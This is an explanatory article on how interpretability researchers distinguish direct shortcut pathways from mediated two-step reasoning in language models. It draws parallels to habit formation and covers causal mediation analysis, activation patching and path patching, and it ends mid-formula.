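# Shortcut causal pathways in neural networks and how interpretability methods detect them

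## Direct and mediated routes through a neural network

A language model given the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" can produce "Austin" in two ways. It can work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. It can also go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because the two cities appear together often enough in its training text that storing a link between them improves its predictions. This second route is a shortcut pathway, since it skips the intermediate step of identifying Texas. Researchers study whether training produces such pathways, how much of a network's behaviour depends on them, and which measurements can distinguish them from two-step reasoning.

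Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and concluded that the model used both routes at once. Their clearest evidence is for the two-step route. They suppressed the internal features that represented Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then completed the sentence with "Sacramento", which shows that some later part of the network uses the state. The swap doesn't show how much the direct route contributes when nobody intervenes, which is harder to determine.

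This is a two-hop question, meaning that its answer follows from two facts joined by an unstated middle term, called the bridge entity (here Texas). Recent models answer a fair share of such questions without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly this way when the prompt was padded with the numbers from 1 to 300. When a model writes no intermediate step, a correct answer alone doesn't show which route produced it.

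### What the wiring allows

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. Only attention can carry information about "Dallas" to the last word of the prompt, "is", where the model predicts the next token. After the final layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at that last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

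No layer overwrites what it receives. It computes something and adds the result on:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what that layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

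Two blocks are enough to see the consequence. Let $x_0$ hold "Dallas" and "capital", and ignore for a moment that the words sit at different positions. Then

$$x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big)$$

Suppose $f_1$ writes "Texas". The block $f_2$ receives the whole sum, so it can combine "Texas" with "capital" and write "Austin". But the sum still contains "Dallas", so $f_2$ could instead have learned to produce "Austin" from "Dallas" and "capital", or it could have learned to do both. In a strictly sequential network, where $x_2 = f_2(f_1(x_0))$, the second block would receive only what the first passed on. A direct route would still be possible, because $f_1$ could learn to copy "Dallas" through, but it would require more capacity.

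Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) observed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that data can either enter or skip each block of a residual network, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. The path lengths follow a binomial distribution, and in an image classifier with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths run through 19 to 35 blocks. Deleting any one layer from a trained sequential network reduced its accuracy to chance, but a trained residual network mostly kept its accuracy after losing a block, since half of its paths survived. These experiments used image classifiers, and language models may not be as resilient, but their paths can be counted the same way. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers of two blocks each, which gives $2^{160}$ paths, or about $10^{48}$, without counting different token positions.

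The architecture allows these paths, but whether a trained network uses a given one has to be tested empirically. The paths can also interact. Because $f_2$ is nonlinear and acts on a sum, its response to "Dallas" can depend on whether "Texas" is also present. A few newer designs run several residual streams in parallel, but Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single one.

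### Direct with respect to what?

A mediated route is a causal path from input to output that passes through a named intermediate quantity, called the mediator, which is "Texas" in the running example. A direct route is a causal path from input to output that bypasses the mediator. These definitions apply regardless of which layers a path passes through.

A route can be long and still be direct with respect to "Texas" if none of its intermediate quantities is "Texas". For example, attention might carry "Dallas" to the final position early on, and the next forty layers might turn it into "large city in the American South", then into something like "inland seat of government nearby", and finally into "Austin". The same route is mediated with respect to "large city in the American South". A route that writes "Texas" in one layer, reads it in the next and skips all the others is short but mediated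 by "Texas".

Elhage and colleagues use "direct path" much more narrowly, for the path on which a token's vector runs down the residual stream to the unembedding without entering any layer. That path cannot answer the Dallas question, since at the final position it carries only the word "is". It can at most predict the next word from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" has to cross at least one attention layer to reach the final position.

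Depth is also a poor guide to mediation in practice. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) computes a depth score for each prompt, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters. The score rises when a model relies more on its later layers. If models handled each extra hop in later layers, questions with more hops should score higher, but they did not. This result is equally compatible with models skipping the intermediate steps and with models fitting all of them into the same range of layers.

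If a network represents Texas in a form that the researcher's label for "Texas" misses, such as one spread over two token positions, a mediated route will look direct. The strength of the evidence that a route is direct therefore depends on how thoroughly the researcher searched for a mediator.

### Three things called shortcuts

The word "shortcut" has an architectural meaning that predates transformers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used "shortcut connections" for connections that skip one or more layers, now more commonly called skip connections. Engineers add them because deep networks train badly without them. Without skip connections, a 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet image classification than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). Adding them reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. Skip connections are built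 into the network before training, regardless of what it later learns, and they make up the residual stream.

Shortcut features are a property of data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows on grass fails on a cow on a beach because it relies heavily on the grass. A pneumonia detector learned to identify the hospital that took the X-ray, in part from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy dropped to chance when they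 varied them.

That account leaves open what path the computation takes inside the network. The network that sorted stars from moons may have computed position through several internal steps. A direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" need not rely on a misleading cue, since Dallas does determine the answer. Misleading cues and direct routes occur together when the data contain a regularity that makes the middle step unnecessary. If "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear in the same sentences, the network can use their co-occurrence to predict correctly without reference to the state, and training may build a direct route from it. That route then fails for a less famous city, which has no such link to its state capital.

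This section covers learned routes that bypass a mediator. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call them factual shortcuts, meaning associations between the subject of a question and its final answer that skip the bridge entity. The survey also uses "shortcuts" for surface heuristics, such as ignoring the order of operations in an arithmetic problem. In recent papers, the word may therefore refer to either, and readers can tell which only from the experiment.

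### Reading an activation

To test whether a network has computed "Texas" by layer 20, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations (the network's internal vectors) as input. The researcher runs the model on many prompts about cities, records the layer 20 vector for each, labels it with the correct state, and fits a simple function, often logistic regression, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe predicts the correct state well above chance for cities outside its training set, the layer contains the state in a form that a simple rule can extract. However, this procedure does not test whether any later layer applies a similar rule.

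The logit lens needs no training. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally runs only at the end:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, roughly what the model would output if computation stopped at that layer. On the Dallas prompt, one would look for "Texas" to rise in the middle layers and for "Austin" to overtake it later. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the lens in a similar way to a chain of polynomial calculations, where the correct intermediate value is known, and measures the probability that the lens assigns to that value. The lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format the output layer uses, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it may not.

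Both methods measure what an activation contains, but they don't show how the rest of the network uses it. Because the network's wiring is additive, a vector written in layer 5 can remain readable in layer 50 even if no layer in between uses it. In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" might be readable only because "Dallas" activates it in any sentence, while the network produces "Austin" through a direct route that doesn't use "Texas".

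Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, measured such a gap in Llama-3.3-70B. The model played both sides of 28 research-planning conversations between speakers of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and they trained probes to read how expert the partner was. The probes were most accurate at layer 8, at 79% against a chance level of 25%. Yet when they injected the difference between two levels of expertise at layer 8, a readout at the last layer moved by only 1% of the distance between the two conditions. The corresponding injection at layer 36 moved it by 86%, although the probes could barely read the attribute by layer 40. The last-layer readout may be unreliable, since it is itself a probe and late probes read this attribute badly. However, a comparison of final activations without any probe showed a similar transition, and injections at layer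 8 barely changed the most probable next tokens. The study covers only one model and a small synthetic corpus.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than its headline result suggests. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of components and removed some that a true/false probe relied on. Removal flipped up to 27% of the model's answers when its output was also sensitive to those components, compared with 6% when only the probe relied on them. On statements not used to select the components, the figures were 12% and 8.5%, compared with 1% for random components.

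Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes can decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. It reports that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, although replacing those activations with ones from another image changed the answer. A researcher who looks for "Texas" in a model's activations and fails to find it therefore can't safely conclude that the model used a direct route.

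### What "it uses a shortcut" can mean

The weakest reading of the claim is that a direct route exists. If one changes "Dallas" to "Oakland" but holds the network's internal representation of "Texas" at its old value, the score for "Austin" still changes. Holding an internal quantity fixed and measuring the effect both require some formal apparatus. With $10^{48}$ paths available, it would be surprising if no effect bypassed the mediator, and even a tiny effect makes the claim true, so this reading is not very interesting on its own.

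A stronger claim is that the direct route carries the answer, so that the network would still print "Austin" if someone blocked the route through "Texas". Routes can contribute to different degrees, and their contributions add up in the residual stream. Two routes can each push towards "Austin" strongly enough to produce it alone. Removing either one then leaves the answer unchanged, and an experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the removed route had contributed nothing.

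Showing that a direct route replaced a mediated one requires snapshots from training, because examining a finished network cannot establish which route came first. The answer must depend on the intermediate step "Texas" in an earlier snapshot, and the same network must give the same answer without it in a later one. The direct route may instead have come first. Pan and colleagues describe this opposite order in small transformers, where a memorising circuit developed early and a general two-step circuit gradually took over. A comparison with habit still requires replacement, because a habit is supposed to begin as a chain of steps and lose the middle ones through practice.

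## What habit formation would predict

According to psychologists who study habits, a rat first learning to press a lever for food presses it because it expects food and wants it. After enough repetition, the sight of the lever triggers the press directly, whether or not the rat still wants the food. In causal terms, the expected outcome at first mediates between the situation and the response, and a habit is a direct path from situation to response that bypasses the expected outcome.

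Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this account the associative dual-process model in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. In this model, training links a stimulus to a response and a response to its outcome. Practice changes which links drive the behaviour, so the older route doesn't have to disappear.

The parallel with a language model is loose in one respect, because food is a consequence of pressing the lever, while "Texas" is a step on the way to "Austin". Watson and colleagues describe a closer parallel, an extension of the habit model in which practice fuses a sequence of actions into a single unit. A person starts the sequence for a reason but doesn't evaluate the steps inside it, so someone who sets out for the dry cleaner's can end up driving to work.

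### A test that changes the mediator

Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams developed the standard test for habits, called outcome devaluation, with rats in the early 1980s. A typical experiment runs as follows:

1. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a reward such as sucrose. Only some presses earn it, so that the rat will keep pressing for a while after the rewards stop.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the sucrose unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the sucrose with illness.
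3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. The experimenter counts the presses and compares them with presses for a reward that has kept its value.

The lever must deliver no sucrose in the last stage. If it did, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Without deliveries, the new value of the sucrose can affect pressing only if the rat remembers that pressing produces sucrose.

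If $R(s, v)$ is the rate of pressing in situation $s$ when the outcome has value $v$, the test estimates

$$R(s, v_{\text{high}}) - R(s, v_{\text{low}})$$

The situation stays the same and only the mediator changes. A large difference means that the rat presses because of the outcome it expects, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. A difference near zero counts as a habit. Lindsey and colleagues used the same logic when they replaced the representation of "Texas" with that of "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and the answer changed. They could set the network's activations directly, whereas an experimenter can change how much a rat values an outcome only from outside. If the devaluation fails, the result looks just like a habit.

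People sometimes behave like the overtrained rat. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes an experiment in a cinema, where people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. People with the same strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. The habit depended on the setting, so a test in the meeting room alone would have missed it.

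The test's main weakness is that researchers infer a habit from the absence of an effect. A rat may also press equally for both rewards because it is confused, never learned which response earns which reward, or is exploring now that the rewards have stopped. Watson and colleagues add that many animal studies are too small for a null result to be reliable. The difference in pressing also tends to shrink as the unrewarded rat gives up, so whether the behavior is judged a habit can depend on how long the presses are counted.

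Group averages can mislead in the opposite direction. When Pool and colleagues tested people with food rewards, about two thirds responded roughly equally for the devalued and the valued food. The other third responded so much more for the valued food that the difference was significant for the whole group, which therefore counted as goal-directed by the usual standard.

Habits are also hard to produce in the laboratory. Rats form them faster when rewards depend on elapsed time than on the number of lever presses, and rats that learn two actions with two different rewards don't seem to form them at all. Tricomi and colleagues found that heavily trained people kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it, but later human experiments with extended training failed to produce habits. Repetition alone may therefore not be enough to form a habit.

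Finding a habit also does not establish that the brain has two systems. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (Yamada and Toda, 2021) models behaviour as a single network of responses and reproduces results from animal experiments by changing only the network's structure. Lesion experiments, however, favour separate circuits. Disabling the inner part of a rat's dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, makes the rat's behaviour habitual, while disabling the outer part makes habitual behaviour goal-directed again.

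### How one route could train another

If practice replaces a chain of steps with a direct link, some learning process has to build that link while the chain still does the work. Murray and Escola (2020), in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning*, modelled such a process. Their simulated striatal neuron receives inputs $x$ from the cortex and $y$ from the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex. It is active or inactive depending on the sign of their weighted sum:

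$$z = \mathrm{sgn}(w \cdot x + v \cdot y)$$

The cortical weights $w$ change only when the output is wrong or barely right. One update is enough to correct it, and then they stop changing. The thalamic weights $v$ follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when its input and the neuron's output are active together, regardless of errors or rewards. Apart from a slow decay, each repetition changes them by

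$$\Delta v \propto \hat{z}\, y$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the correct output. The thalamic route never receives a correction of its own. It learns the correct output only because the cortical route already produces it, which is why the Hebbian learning has to be slow. If it were fast, it would reinforce wrong outputs before the cortical route had corrected them.

The output is right from the first repetition, so further practice doesn't visibly change it. Internally, $v \cdot y$ keeps growing while $w \cdot x$ has no error left to correct, and the thalamus supplies a growing share of the total. Murray and Escola trained a network of 1,000 such neurons on a sequence of patterns, repeating one ten times and showing the others once. When they switched off the cortical input, errors rose for every pattern except the practised one, whose error rate stayed near zero. When they switched off the thalamic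 input instead, the network no longer recalled the practised pattern accurately, because later patterns had overwritten the cortical weights.

The transfer depends on the learning rule. Murray and Escola also ran a version in which both routes learned from reward, one quickly and one slowly. Together the routes produced the correct output, but the slow route could not produce it alone, because the rule did not push the two routes towards the same output. Gradient descent, which is used to train language models, also adjusts all the weights to reduce a shared error and has no built-in transfer rule.

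The model formed habits when the cortical route used reward learning and the thalamic route used Hebbian learning. When Murray and Escola changed the rewarded output after many repetitions, the network kept producing the old one. A network with only the reward-driven route switched to the new output.

The two routes in this model run in parallel and differ in how they learn, not in how many steps they take. Remme, Bergmann and colleagues (2021), in *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*, modelled a case closer to a skipped step. In the hippocampus, a region that stores new memories, signals from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex reach an area called CA1 both directly and through intermediate areas. The longer route delivers its signal 5 to 15 milliseconds later. If the longer route already stores a memory, a cue can make a CA1 cell fire through it. The direct signal from the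 same cue arrives just before the cell fires, and the learning rule strengthens connections whose input shortly precedes firing. Eventually the direct connections can make the cell fire by themselves. In the simulation, transfer in the opposite direction failed because the signal on the longer route arrives too late for the rule to strengthen its connections.

Under simplifying assumptions, Remme and colleagues prove that the direct weights $W$ settle where they minimise

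$$E(W) = \big\langle (W^\top x - \beta V^\top x')^2 \big\rangle$$

Here $W^\top x$ is the direct route's input to the cell, $V^\top x'$ is the longer route's input, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and the brackets denote an average over time. This is a linear regression, so the direct route learns the best linear approximation of the longer one. It should fail wherever the longer route computes something that no weighted sum of the direct inputs can approximate.

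It is less clear which brain structures hand over to which. In the rat experiments that Murray and Escola set out to explain, the animals needed input from motor cortex to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, to learn a sequence of lever presses but not to perform it afterwards. Grillner (2025), in *How circuits for habits are formed within the basal ganglia*, takes the same view of stereotyped movement sequences. Yet Leblois, Boraud and Hansel (2025), in *Reward-driven adaptation of movements requires strong recurrent basal ganglia–cortical loops*, note that many well-learned movements don't need the output of the basal ganglia, although the basal ganglia are important for learning them. The SPEED model (Ashby, Ennis and Spiering, 2007) describes a handover from the basal ganglia to cortex. A slow route through the basal ganglia learns to categorise objects with the help of dopamine,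 and a faster route between areas of cortex picks up the same responses by Hebbian learning.

Hamker, Baladron and Janssen propose that habits and goal-directed actions lie on a continuum. According to the Bernstein Network's summary, *What loops and shortcuts in the brain could be shaping our behavior?* (2025), behaviour stays goal-directed when signals travel through all of the loops that connect cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, and becomes habitual when shortcuts form within these circuits. In *Pallidal Deep Brain Stimulation Enhances Habitual Behavior* (2025), Maith, Apenburg and Hamker simulated several effects of electrical stimulation on such a circuit. The effects that promoted habitual behaviour weakened the influence of the basal ganglia and strengthened that of a shortcut between cortex and thalamus. Hamker, Baladron and Janssen also suggest that future AI models could save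 energy by using habit-like shortcuts, but they do not present this as a finding about existing models.

### A network that learned to read

In a simulation of reading that Harm and Seidenberg published in 2004, an artificial network shifted from a mediated route towards a direct one. The network could get from a word's spelling to its meaning either directly or through its sound. *NDRA*, a later paper on reading aloud, explains that each mapping in this family of models is a small three-layer network. The route from spelling to meaning therefore has its own intermediate layer, and is direct only in the sense that it skips sound.

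Children know what many spoken words mean before they can read, so Harm and Seidenberg first trained their network to map sound to meaning. The network then learned to read 6,000 words and produced the right pronunciation and meaning for almost all of them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *computer model mimics how children read*. Early on, it learned faster with the links between spelling, sound and meaning in place. As its vocabulary grew to include words such as "plain" and "plane", which sound the same but have different meanings, it relied more on the visual route, which goes from spelling to meaning without the sound step.

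The route through sound continued to contribute. In Harm and Seidenberg's account, the two routes jointly determine meaning, and the difficulty of the mappings affects how much each contributes. The shift is partial, which fits a continuum better than a complete switch from one route to the other.

The order of events matches habit formation, but partly because the experimenters taught the network spoken words first. The simulation also doesn't show that the route through sound trained the visual route. Networks of this kind learn from correct answers, so the visual route could have learned the meanings without that help. Homophones also give the direct route an advantage that it lacks in the Dallas question. The sound of "plane" could also mean "plain", but a state has only one capital, so a network loses no information it needs by going through "Texas".

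Brain imaging suggests a related shift in human readers. *Artificial Language Training Reveals the Neural Substrates Underlying Addressed and Assembled Phonologies* compared words adults had practised in an invented language with words they had not. Practised words produced more activity in the pathway that retrieves the pronunciation of a whole word, and less in the pathway that assembles it from parts. But activity in a pathway doesn't show that the pathway produced the answer.

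### Four predictions for artificial networks

If training builds direct routes as practice builds habits, the mediated route should develop before the direct one. In an early snapshot of the network, replacing "Texas" with "California" should then change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The small transformers that Pan and colleagues describe developed the direct route first. A language model could do the same, linking Dallas directly to Austin before it learns to look up state capitals.

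Habit formation also predicts that the mediated route trains the direct one. This is the hardest prediction to test, because both routes can learn from the same text. A researcher could suppress the intermediate step, "Texas", throughout training and see whether the direct route still forms. If it formed just as quickly, the mediated route did not train it. A researcher could also look at the network's mistakes. If a network wrongly places a town in Oklahoma, a direct route that learned from the mediated one should lead from that town to Oklahoma City, even though no training text pairs the two. Developers can cause this kind of transfer by gradually removing written steps from a model's training examples, but that doesn't show that it happens in ordinary training.

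After enough training, changing the mediator should no longer change the output. The network would still print "Austin" after a swap from "Texas" to "California", much as a rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The effect of the swap should shrink during training, and shrink sooner for cities that appear often in the training text.

The swap test has the same problems as the devaluation test. A swap can fail to change the answer because the researcher altered the wrong activations, so the test needs a control in which the same swap does change the answer, for example with little-known towns. Averaging over prompts can hide a difference between cities with a direct route and cities without one, as averaging over participants did in the experiment by Pool and colleagues. The researcher also has to repeat the swap on earlier snapshots of the network, to rule out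 the possibility that it never used "Texas" at all.

The old route may survive unused. Rats became goal-directed again when experimenters disabled the habit circuit, so the older circuit must still have worked. If a network behaved the same way, swapping "Texas" would have no effect until someone blocked the direct route, and would then change the answer again. But in Murray and Escola's model, the original route lost the practised pattern when later training overwrote the weights, so a network's old route might also be lost. The outcome in a language model probably depends on what else uses those weights. Training should preserve the link from "Texas" to "Austin" if the network still needs it for hundreds of smaller Texan towns, even when its answer for Dallas no longer depends on that link.

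## How direct and indirect effects are defined and measured

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside the network changes the intermediate step but not the city. To measure the direct effect, a researcher must change the city while holding the state at its original value. Epidemiologists needed both measurements long before language models existed, to learn whether a treatment works directly or through something else it causes.

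*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines these quantities with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They treat the headache with aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

### Four effects

Let $a$ be the old input and $b$ the new one. $M(a)$ is the value that the mediator takes under input $a$, and $Y(b, m)$ is the output when the input is $b$ and someone sets the mediator to $m$. The total effect lets the mediator follow the input:

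$$TE = Y(b, M(b)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

In the running example, $a$ is the prompt about Dallas, $b$ is the same prompt about Oakland, and $M$ is the network's representation of the U.S. state. $Y$ can be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".

The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one value that the researcher picks, as if every patient took the same dose of aspirin:

$$CDE(m) = Y(b, m) - Y(a, m)$$

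The natural direct effect leaves the mediator at the value it had under the old input:

$$NDE = Y(b, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

For a single prompt, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect with the state held at Texas. The two differ when averaged over many prompts, because the natural direct effect holds each prompt at its own state. They can also differ for one patient if the researcher sets a dose other than the one the patient would take without treatment. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that helps him only in combination with aspirin. Without treatment he takes no aspirin, so his natural direct effect is zero, but his controlled direct effect at a full dose of aspirin is not. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992, under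 the name "pure direct effect".

The natural indirect effect keeps the old input and gives the mediator the value it would take under the new one:

$$NIE = Y(a, M(b)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

The indirect effect has no controlled version. Isolating it would require blocking the direct route, but holding a variable fixed blocks only the routes that pass through it, and the direct route has no intermediate variable to hold fixed.

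### When the parts do not add up

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. Neural networks are not linear, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Let the mediator copy the input, so that $m = x$, and let

$$y = x + 2m + 3xm$$

Suppose $m = x$ and $y = x + 2m + 3xm$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ goes from 0 to 6, so the total effect is 6. Raising $x$ to 1 while holding $m$ at 0 gives a direct effect of 1. Raising $m$ to 1 while holding $x$ at 0 gives an indirect effect of 2. The remaining 3 comes from the $3xm$ term, which can't be assigned to either path alone because it is zero unless both $x$ and $m$ change.

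The numbers look different to a researcher who starts from the full run, with $x = m = 1$, and removes one route at a time. Resetting $m$ to 0 lowers $y$ by 5. Resetting $x$ to 0 where it enters the formula directly, while $m$ stays at 1, lowers $y$ by 4. These losses add up to 9, because each removal also destroys the product. Pearl proved the relation that does hold in general:

$$TE(a \to b) = NDE(a \to b) - NIE(b \to a)$$

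The total effect equals the direct effect of the change minus the indirect effect of reversing that change. In the example, $6 = 1 - (-5)$.

Now let $y = \max(x, m)$. Either route alone can raise $y$ from 0 to 1, so the direct, indirect, and total effects are all 1. Removing only one route from the full run leaves $y$ unchanged, as with two routes that can each produce "Austin" alone. A researcher who instead added one route at a time would credit each with the entire answer.

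Pearl's patient is the opposite case. If the drug ($x$) works only with aspirin ($m$) and aspirin does nothing alone, then the outcome is $y = xm$. The natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures him.

| Formula, with $m = x$ | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Loss if the mediated route is removed | Loss if the direct route is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
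| $x + 2m$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $x + 2m + 3xm$ | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| $\max(x, m)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $xm$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the linear formula gives each route a definite share of the total. For the other formulas, the direct route's share has at least two defensible values, so a single percentage reported in a paper reflects a choice among them.

### Why a network is easier to test than a patient

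To find a patient's natural direct effect, a doctor would have to observe how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug with that same dose of aspirin. Robins and Greenland pointed out that this would mean testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely possible. Epidemiologists instead estimate average effects under assumptions about which variables influence which. Some effects, including Pearl's example of an effect along one chosen path, cannot be estimated from population data even under the strong assumption that the unobserved influences on each variable are independent.

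A researcher can run a trained network on the same input repeatedly and can record and overwrite any activation. They can therefore compute $Y(b, M(a))$ without statistical assumptions by running the network on $a$, recording the mediator's value, and then running the network on $b$ with the mediator set to that value.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1. To find how much of the change passed through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it had taken for "man".

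Another experiment changed "she" to "he" in the prompts and treated the attention weights of all heads as the mediator. (An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions separately.) The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, and the indirect effect was larger in all but the smallest model. The two effects need not add up to the total in a nonlinear network, so this has to be checked in each case.

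Even with exact reruns, the researcher has to decide which of a network's activations count as "Texas", whereas aspirin is easy to identify.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the usual way to run these counterfactuals. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps, which look like this for the Dallas prompt:

1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and record the activation at one site, such as the residual stream at the last position after layer 20.
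2. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and record the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite the chosen site with the activation from step 1. The later layers compute their outputs from the altered value.
4. Compare the logits with those from step 2, and repeat the procedure for other sites.

In step 3 the input is still $a$ but the site has the value $M(b)$, so the change in the output is the natural indirect effect through that site. Lindsey and colleagues estimated a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku by adjusting individual features instead of copying a whole activation.

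A patch at layer 20 can change the answer to "Sacramento" even if the patched site didn't hold "California". The Oakland run may already have computed its answer by that layer, and the patch may have copied "Sacramento" into the Dallas run. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a way to rule this out. The experiment used Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, and prompts that list examples such as "Sydney, Canberra" before a new city, so the model has to infer that it should name the country's capital. The patched activation came from a prompt about universities and telephone calling codes, which didn't require the model to compute a capital.

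Patching a single pair of attention heads in layer 24 moved the capital of the other prompt's country into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time, and into first place more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads' outputs were similar for prompts about the same country even when one prompt named a city and another a university, which makes it less likely that the heads carried the university's name instead of the country.

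### What goes round the site

These figures show that information about the country passes through the two heads and affects the answer, but not how much of the country's effect bypasses them. In the formula $y = x + 2m + 3xm$, patching $m = 1$ into the run with $x = 0$ gives 2. It would still give 2 if the first term were $100x$, so a large indirect effect is compatible with a direct effect of any size.

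To measure the direct effect, a researcher runs the Oakland prompt, holds the site at its Dallas value, and compares the result with the ordinary Dallas run. Activation patching with the two prompts exchanged uses the same intervention but compares the result with the unpatched Oakland run. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4 logits on the Dallas prompt and trails by 4 on the Oakland prompt, but trails by only 1 on the Oakland prompt when the Dallas activation is patched in. The 3-logit shift from the unpatched Oakland run is the indirect effect of changing Oakland to Dallas. The 5-logit gap to the ordinary Dallas run is the size of the direct effect of changing Dallas to Oakland. Patching studies usually report only the shift from the unpatched run.

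### Path patching

Activation patching at a site affects everything downstream, so it can't separate the effects of the site's outgoing connections. Suppose one attention head, the state head, writes the state at the last position, and a later head, the capital head, seems to retrieve the capital. The capital head may read the state and produce the answer, or the state head may influence the output without going through the capital head, which only strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary activation patching can't distinguish these two arrangements.

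Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to tell them apart. They studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary". Applied to the Dallas prompt, their procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the Oakland prompt and record the output of every attention head.
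2. Run the Dallas prompt and record the same outputs.
3. Run the Dallas prompt with the state head set to its Oakland output and all other heads frozen at their Dallas outputs. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record the input that the capital head would receive.
4. Run the Dallas prompt once more, replace only the capital head's input with the one from step 3, and let everything after it recompute. Compare the logits with those of the ordinary Dallas run.

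Freezing the other heads stops the state head from influencing the capital head through them. The final change in the logits therefore estimates the state head's effect on the output through the capital head.

The receiver can also be the end of the residual stream, just before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect on the output, but it is direct only with respect to other attention heads. Because the MLP layers recompute their outputs, one of them could turn "California" into "Sacramento" on a path that this test counts as direct.

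Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a residual network with two blocks this gives

$$x_2 = p + f_1(q) + f_2\big(r + f_1(s)\big)$$

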